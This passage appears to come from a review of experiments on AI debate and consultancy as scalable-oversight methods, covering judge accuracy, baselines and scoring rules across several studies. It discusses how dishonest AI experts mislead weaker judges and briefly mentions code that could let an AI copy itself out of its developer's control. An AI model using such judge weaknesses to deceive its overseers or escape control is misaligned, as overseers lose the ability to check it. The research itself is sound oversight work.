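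Michael and colleagues found similar problems when people did the debating, though they had only about 25 wrong verdicts for each protocol. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In consultancy, the usual problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it, which contributed to 52% of wrong verdicts in their study and 74% in Khan and colleagues'.

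These tables probably overstate how many mistakes came from inadequate quotes. The researchers labelled the mistakes with the story and the right answer in front of them, and in hindsight they could nearly always find a better quote. They could easily have put a judge who had enough evidence but weighed it badly in the same category as one who had too little. Still, if judges had often struggled to follow the reasoning, more than 2% of the errors should have looked like failures of logic.

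Quoting more of the story doesn't necessarily make judges more accurate. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. A dishonest consultant chooses all the quotes, whereas in a debate an opponent looks for passages that support the other answer. Debaters can also challenge each other's claims. Michael and colleagues emphasise this second difference, arguing that a judge can put more trust in a claim that an informed opponent has failed to refute.

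Arnesen and colleagues compared four protocols that help to separate these explanations. The accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately; the researchers average the two verdicts | 72% |
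| Double consultancy | Both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points didn't depend on the debaters replying to each other. Hearing a case for each answer added four points, and seeing the two cases side by side added another three. The remaining two points may not come from rebuttal either, because only the debaters had trained against an opponent. When Arnesen and colleagues cut the debates to one turn, so that no reply was possible, the judge was just as accurate.

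Khan and colleagues' model judges also gained nothing from longer debates, and were most accurate after only one or two rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used very different tasks and likewise found no measurable effect from removing the rebuttals. These results are a problem for the original argument for debate, which relied on debaters exposing each other's errors.

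The debaters may have been too weak to test rebuttal fairly. Arnesen and colleagues used a small model, and they say it may not have engaged meaningfully with its opponent. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for how well it responded to the other side, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Replies seem to have mattered more when people debated, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in those debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. But nobody in that study judged two human consultants side by side, so it can't show how much the replies helped.

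Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's success on hidden stories comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, because the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. That reading is reasonable, but the studies differed in more than whether the judge could see the story. Michael and colleagues' debates also differed from Parrish and colleagues' in length and in letting the judge ask questions. The baselines differed too, since Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving judges the best snippets from both sides, while the later studies compared it with consultancy or no help. On the evidence so far, the clearest benefit of debate on this task is that it gives two experts opposite reasons to search the story and shows the judge what both found.

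## Missing information, missing ability and the choice of baseline

Finding the right passage helps a judge only if the judge can tell what it means. Most judges could do this with the hidden stories, which were popular fiction, and Khan and colleagues traced hardly any wrong verdicts to faulty logic. Once a debater had quoted the decisive lines, an ordinary reader could usually work out the answer.

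An ability gap is harder to close. Suppose an expert has to argue, falsely, that the square root of 3 is rational, meaning that it equals one whole number divided by another. The expert points out that the fractions 17/10, 173/100 and 1732/1000 get closer and closer to it, and that other fractions come as close as anyone could want. The expert then concludes that a number fractions approach in this way must itself be a fraction. That last step is false, but the judge can reread the whole argument and may still see nothing wrong with it. If an opponent points to the bad step, the judge has to decide between two experts who disagree about a principle of mathematics, and neither can settle the matter by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen.

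Some ability gaps are easier to overcome. A judge who can't work out whether 2,047 is a prime number can still check an expert's claim that it equals 23 times 89. The original proposal for debate relied on disputes reaching a claim that the judge could check like this. As Khan and colleagues note, its judge had to rule on only one component of the argument, and that ruling settled the whole debate. Their own judges instead read and weighed a full transcript. When the story is hidden, verified quotes give the judge reliable evidence almost at once. An argument about mathematics or economics may take a long time to reach a claim that the judge can settle, if it ever does.

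### The trials with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues turned to hidden stories after failing to make debate work without them. They first used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge, with questions from ten public benchmarks. Each debater argued for a different answer, and the judge picked one. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the judge was less accurate than a single model answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

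The comparison was slightly biased against debate, because the single-model score was the best result from four prompting methods and so partly reflected luck. But GPT-4 was already right more than 70% of the time on all of these benchmarks, so it needed little help. The researchers therefore tried GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. After reading some of the debates, they concluded that the problem this time was the debaters, because GPT-4 didn't know enough science to argue persuasively for the right answer.

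These trials had no gap between the experts and the judge. To create an ability gap, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a weaker model. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

An experiment on missing ability needed experts that knew much more than the judge but that the judge could still follow. Few pairs of models met both conditions in 2023. Hiding the text from the judge avoided this problem, because even GPT-4-Turbo then had to rely on the experts. The judge's ability still mattered. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates about the stories, its accuracy fell significantly after the second round.

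Dan Valentine, one of the paper's co-authors, later suggested another reason for the failures. He thought that a debate transcript added a lot of noise to the judge's decision, which mostly did harm when the judge would have done well alone. Suppose, for illustration, that debates correct half of a judge's wrong answers but talk the judge out of one right answer in eight. A judge who starts at 80% accuracy gains 10 points and loses 10, so the debates seem useless. A judge who hasn't seen the story starts at 50%, gains 25 points, loses about 6, and ends up near 69%. Debates correct and mislead the judge at the same rates in both cases, but only the experiment with the hidden story looks like a success.

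The failed trials don't show that debate is worthless when nothing is hidden. Success on stories the judge can't read is also a poor guide to what will happen when judges have knowledge of their own that they could be talked out of. Kenton and colleagues found that debate's advantage over an unaided judge became inconsistent on tasks with no hidden text.

### What hidden text leaves out

In Khan and colleagues' main experiment with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo was both expert and judge, so there was no ability gap. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was more capable than the debaters, which were a small Llama model. These results mostly describe what happens when a competent judge is missing a document. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that unequal access to a text may not be the best stand-in for differences in reasoning ability.

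Khan and colleagues list the same limitation and add that a stronger model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite. They expect useful versions of debate to need some equivalent of the verified quote. In physics this might be experimental data, and in mathematics the debaters might need access to simulators. They also doubt that results from short stories will hold where there is much more evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

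Still, missing information is a real problem for supervisors. Nobody will read every document that an AI system has read, and even a supervisor who could understand them all may have time for only a few pages. The stories are a reasonable model of that situation, but a poor model of one where the supervisor has read everything and still doesn't understand it.

A commenter named Ryan questioned the scope of the hidden-story paper soon after it was announced on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. He liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the findings. He called hidden-passage debate "pretty narrow as far as domains go". To him, it seemed to assume that AI systems and their judges would be equally smart and differ only in what they knew, which might turn out to be true but was far from certain. He also thought readers should take the result as "we found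 a case where debate works well", since he understood that there were negative results elsewhere. He thought a more natural test would use physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and compare debate with letting that judge solve the problems alone.

Valentine agreed that the domain was narrow and promised to qualify the abstract. The revised version limits the main claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and says that the judges were otherwise as capable as the experts. He gave the failed trials little weight because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. He also thought it mattered little whether debate could help a model judge others as capable as itself. Supervision needs debate to help a weaker judge, and he considered hidden information a good way to study that until better models arrived.

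Valentine then said he would change his mind about debate if GPT-5's debates didn't help GPT-4 judge tasks at which GPT-5 was far better. He wanted to see this tested once GPT-5 existed, with nothing hidden from GPT-4, by comparing how well GPT-4 did with and without the debates.

Ryan had also asked about human debaters with GPT-4 as the judge. Valentine replied that the team had run its GPT-4 judge on the transcripts of Michael and colleagues' human debates. GPT-4 was more accurate on debates than on consultancies, and agreed with the human judges much more often. However, those debaters had been trying to persuade people. Valentine expected that debaters who knew they were addressing a language model would try strange adversarial tactics, and he wouldn't have been surprised if some of them worked.

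### Newer tests of ability

Models have since become good enough for experiments like the one Valentine wanted. Elasky and colleagues showed judges everything the experts could see. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

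Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. The ability gap between debater and judge, measured by how many problems each could solve alone, did not explain the difference. In one pairing where the critic had no measurable effect, the debater solved 65% of the programming problems and the judge 52%. The gap was smaller in one pairing where the critic helped, with the debater solving 74% and the judge 65%.

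Debate's success depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also had to check the critic's objections, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support this explanation but can't establish it as a general rule.

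This looks more like the prime-number example than the square-root-of-3 example. A judge who can't write the program may still be able to follow one input through it. When Valentine's condition does hold, it may be because the experts have found something the judge can check. If so, we learn little about arguments that contain nothing the judge can check.

Overall strength is also a crude measure of an ability gap, because a judge who is weaker in general may know a particular topic well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate, and uses the same debater throughout. The paper endorses Kenton and colleagues' view that the gap in such experiments should ideally come from several abilities, such as reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. If debate generally helps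 humans correct their judgments but doesn't help weaker models do so, experiments with weak model judges will understate what debate can do for people.

### Measuring how much of the gap closes

The choice of gap also affects how researchers measure success. The formula for performance gap recovered is:

(accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (informed accuracy − unaided accuracy)

GPT-4-Turbo scored 48 on questions about stories it couldn't see, 75.6 when it judged debates about them, and 92.5 when it could read the whole story. Debate therefore closed (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or 62%, of the gap between having no help and having the whole story.

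The calculation for human judges is less certain. They scored 60% unaided and 88% with debate, but Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the story. They borrowed a figure of 89% from Pang and colleagues, whose readers had answered the HARD questions with the text in front of them. With that figure, debate recovers 28 of the 29 points between unaided and informed judges, or 97%. But Pang's readers chose among four answers, and careful readers disputed some of the questions. Khan and colleagues removed the disputed questions and offered only two answers. Informed readers should therefore have done better, which is why Khan and colleagues describe 89% as a lower bound. If informed readers would have scored 100%, debate recovered 28 of 40 points, or 70%.

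The unaided score is also uncertain because it comes from a separate batch of only 24 questions, so the table includes results for a true score of 50%. It also includes a ceiling of 92.5%, GPT-4-Turbo's score with the whole story, in case informed people would have done no better.

| Accuracy of informed readers | Gap recovered if unaided accuracy is 60% | Gap recovered if unaided accuracy is 50% |
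|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 97% |
| 92.5% | 86% | 89% |
| 100% | 70% | 76% |

The ceiling matters much more than the floor here. With the same 88% accuracy, debate could nearly close the gap or leave almost a third of it open, depending on how accurately people answer when they can read the stories. Nobody measured that, though it would have been easy to give a few people the stories and the same questions.

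An ability gap makes the ceiling harder to find, because an experimenter can't give a judge a missing skill the way they can give it a missing story. The usual substitute is the accuracy of a stronger model, but the difference between the stronger and weaker models' accuracies may be too small to divide by safely. In one pairing, Elasky and colleagues' models solved 74% and 65% of the programming problems, a difference of only 8.5 points before rounding. If those scores served as the ceiling and the floor, a two-point change in the judge's accuracy would move the result by more than 20 percentage points.

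A high score also doesn't prove that the judge supervised the expert. A judge who believes a well-informed, honest expert can recover the entire gap without checking any of the expert's claims.

### The trouble with a consultant who is wrong half the time

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use this problem to criticise judge accuracy as a measure of oversight. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score highly on judge accuracy, although it amounts to no oversight.

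Ordinary consultancy avoids this, because a judge can't beat 50% just by agreeing with the consultant. This makes it a useful test of whether a judge can resist a misleading expert.

This baseline, in which a single expert defends an answer chosen at random, is much less useful for finding out whether debate is worth using. Sudhir and colleagues observe, following Kenton and colleagues, that beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. A developer would rarely supervise a model by making it defend random answers. It would be more natural to ask the model for its best answer and check that, and a protocol should beat this approach before anyone adds a second expert.

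The unaided judge isn't a much better baseline on hidden stories. It has no information about the story, so almost any protocol that provides a relevant quote will beat it. When nothing is hidden, the unaided judge is a strong baseline that developers could use in practice. The case for debate looks weaker on those tasks partly because debate is being compared with a better alternative.

Some researchers have tried to compare debate with consultancy more fairly. Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge a consultant for each answer, which removed most of debate's advantage over a single consultant. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the model defends the solution it has produced. They also replaced plain accuracy with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the expert, and a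 judge who always says "correct" will have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. Debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points on the new measure in the three pairings where it helped. This is stronger evidence for debate than a similar lead over a consultant who has to lie half the time.

A proposal on the AI Alignment Forum argued that open consultancy could also be a safe way to supervise a deceptive model. The reasoning was that if developers reward the expert for being convincing, and the truth is easier to argue for, even an expert that wants to deceive will learn to choose the truth. Akbir Khan, the lead author of the hidden-story paper, replied that this may be true in debate but that there is no basis for it in consultancy. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of them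 would accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to compare them.

His own team's results give the proposal some support, at least for stories. They calculated accuracy for consultancy by averaging how often judges believed a consultant with the right answer and how often they rejected one with the wrong answer. Human judges averaged 78%, so they must have believed the right consultants 56 percentage points more often than the wrong ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, which averaged 54%, the difference was only 8 points. People therefore found the truth much more convincing even without an opponent, but they had verified quotes, which Khan's example lacks. Khan and colleagues also found that when a model was judging, selecting for more persuasive arguments helped the wrong consultants more than the right ones. Open consultancy seems a good baseline for today's fairly honest models, but it would be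 a risky way to supervise a model trying to deceive.

### Scoring the expert instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an expert gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the same protocol twice on each question, once with the expert arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, the experimenter records how strongly the judge ends up believing the answer that the expert defended. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first belief minus the logarithm of the second:

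log(belief in the true answer when the expert defends it) − log(belief in the false answer when the expert defends it)

The councillor with the rusting bridge hears an expert blame the drain, which is the true cause, and gives the drain an 80% chance. In a separate run, she hears the same expert blame the salt and gives the salt 60%. The two figures needn't add up to 100%, because she heard a different argument in each run. The agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. Because the difference is positive, even though she would have believed the lie, an expert who wants her agreement does better by telling the truth.

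The next table compares her with two other judges, assuming that each reacts the same way to every question. The accuracy column is for an expert who chooses the right answer 90% of the time.

| Judge | Belief in the true answer when the expert defends it | Belief in the false answer when the expert defends it | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
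| The councillor | 80% | 60% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Resists false arguments | 80% | 30% | 100% | 0.98 |

The agent score difference can distinguish the councillor from the judge who believes everything, without any assumption about how often the expert will choose to lie. Accuracy can't, because both side with the expert every time. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the expert takes, so the two beliefs do add up to 100%. The agent score difference then gives the same information as a score for the judge's beliefs.

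It also allows a sensible comparison with an unaided judge, who rewards the expert for agreeing with what the judge already thought. If the judge hasn't seen the story and stays at 50–50, the score is zero, because the expert gets the same reward for a true answer as for a false one.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the experts had a calculator and the judge did not, which created a gap in tools as well as in ability. They used a different scoring rule, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The unaided judge scored 1.24, and a judge who heard a single argument for one answer scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the expert, scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

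Debate looks like an enormous improvement over consultancy but only a modest one over no help at all. The experiment used one judge model and 100 easy problems, so it is far from certain that the modest improvement would hold elsewhere. The researchers blame consultancy's poor result on the conversation, which they think let the expert manipulate the judge. That may be right, but they also gave the consultants different instructions, telling them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

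The measure has its own limits. It still requires gold labels, and it relies on a model's ability to act out honesty and deception on request, while a model that really intended to deceive might argue quite differently. Because the measure averages over many questions, a protocol could also score well while still rewarding a rare and disastrous lie. Sudhir and colleagues suggest also examining the worst scores in future tests, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

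## Do results carry over to other tasks?

To learn whether results on hidden stories predict results elsewhere, researchers have to run the same protocols with the same models on several tasks. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with nine tasks of 128 questions each, which took about five million calls to language models. Three of the tasks hide a text from the judge, as the story experiments do. In the other six, the judge sees everything the experts see.

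### Nine tasks, one set of protocols

| Task | What the judge chooses between | What only the experts see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Two answers to a question about a story | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a factual question | A Wikipedia article |
| GPQA-extractive | Two answers to a hard science question | A specialist's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA | Two answers to a hard science question | Nothing |
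| MMLU | Two answers to an exam question | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Two answers to a question that invites a misconception | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Two short programs meant to solve a school maths problem | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Two chains of reasoning about a logic puzzle | Nothing |
| MMMU | Two answers to a college-level question with an image | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, played the expert. The judge was one of four models: Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. For each turn, the debater wrote four arguments and used the one it rated most persuasive. The team ran consultancy twice on every question, once for each answer. The baselines were an unaided judge and, on the three tasks with a hidden text, a judge that could read the text.

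The next table sets the main findings from the hidden-story experiments against the results of Kenton and colleagues.

| Finding on hidden stories | Tasks with a hidden text | Tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy with an assigned answer | Held | Held for text questions, uncertain for images |
| Debate beats the unaided judge | Held, except with the weakest judge | Small, absent or reversed, depending on the judge |
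| A judge who reads the text beats debate | Held for every judge | Doesn't apply |
| Stronger debaters make the judge more accurate | Held, but the gain was smaller | Little or no gain |
| Extra rounds make no significant difference | Held | Held |

### Debate against consultancy and against no help

Debate's lead over consultancy carried over best, appearing on science, exam, maths and logic questions as well as on hidden texts. It is in doubt only on the image questions. According to the paper's main text, consultancy did significantly worse there than the other protocols, but an appendix shows no clear difference between consultancy and debate.

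This is also the least informative finding, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues would have counted two other results as strong evidence for debate: a significant lead over the unaided judge, and accuracy on hidden texts that matched a judge who reads them. They report seeing neither, although debate did beat the unaided judge when there was a hidden text.

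When nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate helped depended on which model was judging. On the five text-only tasks of this kind, debate helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than unaided. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11).

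Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap between judge and debaters for debate to close. Setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro is fair, but setting aside Gemma is harder to justify because scalable oversight is meant for judges much weaker than the experts. Even without those two, a single *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate helps. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* is blunter, describing the DeepMind team as getting no positive results on tasks such as GPQA and MMLU. Later results on tasks without a hidden text are also mixed, including those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

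The judges' mistakes also look different from those on hidden stories. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from TruthfulQA and 12 from PrOntoQA, which gives a set of premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks what follows from them. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA failures, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Khan and colleagues had found an invalid leap of logic in only 2% of the wrong verdicts on stories. Their judges were people and Gemini is a model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that hidden stories rarely test whether a judge can follow a hard argument.

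Debates on TruthfulQA failed for other reasons. In six of the 12 cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. One dispute could not be settled without outside facts. The judge was inattentive in two cases and made a logical error in another. In the remaining two, the honest debater argued badly. Ambiguity was a smaller problem in the story experiments because the researchers had filtered out most of the ambiguous questions.

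Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may partly explain debate's poor results. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so judging a debate is a much less familiar task for a model. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training on judging would help. This is plausible, since Arnesen and colleagues' judge agreed with consultants too readily until they trained it. But a result from a model that hasn't been trained to judge may then reflect that model's habits as much as the protocol.

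### Why reading the text beat everything else

On all three tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it read the text itself, even Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge should use information directly where it can.

A debate about a text can't give the judge any evidence that isn't already in the text. The debaters only select passages from it, and one of them does so to support a wrong answer. With three rounds of 150 words a turn, the debate is at most 900 words, including the arguments. A judge with the full text has no such limit, and nobody is trying to mislead it. Debate could still work better than giving the judge the full text if the text were so long or difficult that the judge had trouble following it, but a QuALITY story is only about 5,000 tokens, and the other two tasks use shorter or more helpful texts.

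When the judge is a language model, the obvious alternative to debate is to give it the documents. When a judge has read everything and still can't tell which answer is right, there is no similar alternative, and debate had little or no measured benefit in those cases.

### The same science questions with and without a hidden text

The nine tasks differ in subject, difficulty and style, so the hidden text may not be the only reason debate did better on some of them. GPQA allows a closer comparison because it appears in two forms. In the ordinary version, the experts and the judge see only a hard question in biology, physics or chemistry and two possible answers. In GPQA-extractive, the experts also get a specialist's explanation of the correct answer, which they can quote to the judge.

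The unaided judge faces the same task in both versions, a question and two answers, so any difference in how much debate helps must come from the debates. But the comparison can't show much by itself. Kenton and colleagues chart each version separately but test for significance only across groups of tasks. With 128 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is large enough to hide a modest benefit.

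The explanation also gives the judge something checkable, in the form of verified quotes, while making the experts far better informed. Khan and colleagues had given up on GPQA because GPT-4 didn't know enough science to argue well for the right answer, and a model that has just read a specialist's explanation no longer has that problem. If debate works better on GPQA-extractive, the reason may be the quotes or the experts' added knowledge. Researchers could separate the two by letting the experts read the explanation but not quote it.

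GPQA-extractive is also an imperfect scientific version of the hidden story because a specialist wrote its explanation to show why one answer is correct. A debater defending the other answer must find support in an argument against that answer, while an honest opponent may need to quote only the conclusion. Fiction writers don't write stories to settle quiz questions, and a debater with the wrong answer can often find lines in a story that seem to support it. A scientific paper or a set of raw measurements would give both sides more material for their arguments and would be closer to the evidence scientists argue over.

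### Stronger debaters and longer debates

Khan and colleagues' most hopeful result was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested this with five debaters: the four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four arguments. Each debater gave only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings spread equally over the nine tasks.

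On tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On the other tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because a judge who can't see the text depends more on the debaters to find evidence than a judge who has all the information, and better debaters find more of it.

Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew as debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues saw slight signs of this on tasks with hidden texts and no clear trend on other tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, since picking the most persuasive argument is a simple way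 to approximate what training would do.

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any type of task. Khan and colleagues' model judges didn't benefit from extra rounds either, but on stories that could be because the decisive quotes came out in the opening statements. That explanation doesn't work for a logic puzzle that both sides and the judge can already see, where replies should be most useful. The PrOntoQA transcripts suggest that the honest debater may make the right reply and the judge may fail to act on it.

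Showing the judge six worked examples didn't significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step before answering had no effect or made it do worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that when a weaker judge reasons for itself, it gives less weight to the experts' better reasoning.

### When experts choose their own side

Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy and open debate, in which the expert argues for the answer it prefers. They reused their existing conversations, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. The expert was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of image questions.

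In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the expert was wrong as when it was right. Open debate made judges a little less accurate when the expert was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

To illustrate this trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that in open consultancy the judge sides with the expert 90% of the time, whether the expert is right or wrong, and that in open debate the judge sides with the expert 80% of the time when the expert is right and 50% when the expert is wrong.

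| How often the expert is right | Judge's accuracy in open consultancy | Judge's accuracy in open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 80% | 76% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 71% | 67% | 71% |

When the expert is right 88% of the time, consultancy is more accurate overall, even though the judge misses nine in ten of the expert's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that open consultancy was more accurate overall on hidden texts, where the expert made the fewest mistakes. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, but weaker judges still did better with consultancy.

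For training, the judge's reaction to mistakes matters more than its overall accuracy. An expert that earns as much approval for a wrong answer as for a right one has no reason to correct its errors, and the approval may reinforce them. Open debate at least makes honest mistakes less rewarding. The hidden-story studies mostly assigned the answers, so they couldn't show this. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants defending wrong answers misled judges more often when they preferred the answer than when they had been assigned it. They think this is because questions that fool a strong expert are harder than average, so they are likely to fool a weaker judge too.

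### Thirteen judges and four datasets

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of models on far fewer questions. They took 20 questions from each of four datasets (QuALITY, BoolQ, PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA) and tried 13 models as both judges and debaters. Debates had three rounds, and judges couldn't see the texts that the QuALITY and BoolQ questions were about.

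They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system. If *J* is the judge's rating and *D* is the debaters' rating, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right half the time, and one rated 200 points higher is right about 76% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used that score as a rough measure of general ability.

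On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but debates between more capable models were neither easier nor harder to judge. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, the main text says that the capability of judges and debaters mostly made little difference, but an appendix describes the trends on all the datasets as similar. If BoolQ really is different, this may be because models already know many of the facts, and a weak judge that knows the answer has little to gain from being more capable. Kenton and colleagues had warned that BoolQ's articles might be unnecessary.

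Engels and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But the debaters' flat ratings mean that their ability made little difference to the judge's accuracy, even on QuALITY, which counts somewhat against Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters produce better verdicts. The experiment is too small to overturn that finding, because all the judges answered the same 20 questions in each dataset and a few unusual questions could change the slope of a trend. Still, the similar trend on hidden stories and logic puzzles is some evidence that the quality of the judge matters on both.

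### Asking the experts to settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether cooperation between experts would work better for a weak judge than debate, in which they compete. In their protocol, two experts who disagree look for the "crux", a premise or step in the reasoning that explains why they disagree. For example, two engineers arguing about a rusty bridge might trace their disagreement to whether the drain was blocked before the rust appeared. After each exchange, an expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads it and decides.

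Jiang and colleagues tested this on expert-level questions with no hidden information. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers kept only the 620 cases in which the experts initially disagreed and exactly one was right.

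| Who decides, and with what help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading both experts' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after the experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better expert in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

On average, the arguments in the debates here did not help the judge beyond narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which was always right. Accuracy was almost 30 points higher with debate, but the unaided judge had to choose from all the options in a multiple-choice question. Guessing between the two debated answers would score 50%, and the judge did no better than that on average.

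Results varied widely around the average. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% of debates between one pair of experts and 69% between the other, so the arguments did help it somewhat. Gemma scored 50% and 47% on the same debates. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time after a debate, which is worse than guessing at random. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that debate helped some judges and harmed others on questions where no information was hidden from the judge.

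Judges did better with two separate arguments than with a debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and experts. In Arnesen and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, however, debate was slightly better than two separate consultancies. Weak judges may find a long debate about graduate-level science harder to follow than two self-contained explanations. Jiang and colleagues suggest something similar for the hardest questions.

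Their own protocol beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. But it is doubtful whether the judge was supervising anything. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is very close to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' imaginary OpenTrust protocol, in which the judge always believes the expert. A supervisor could have scored slightly higher by asking only the better expert, which on every dataset was Claude Sonnet 4 in one pair and Kimi K2 in the other.

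The experts could also persuade each other of the wrong answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, the cooperative protocol scored only 38–39%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and acknowledge that neither protocol would be safe with dishonest models. In a further test, cooperation no longer beat debate when the judge was stronger. So cooperation may be a good way to get answers from honest models, but it lacks the main safeguard that debate was meant to provide, an opponent with a reason to expose a lie.

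### Finding the error instead of choosing the answer

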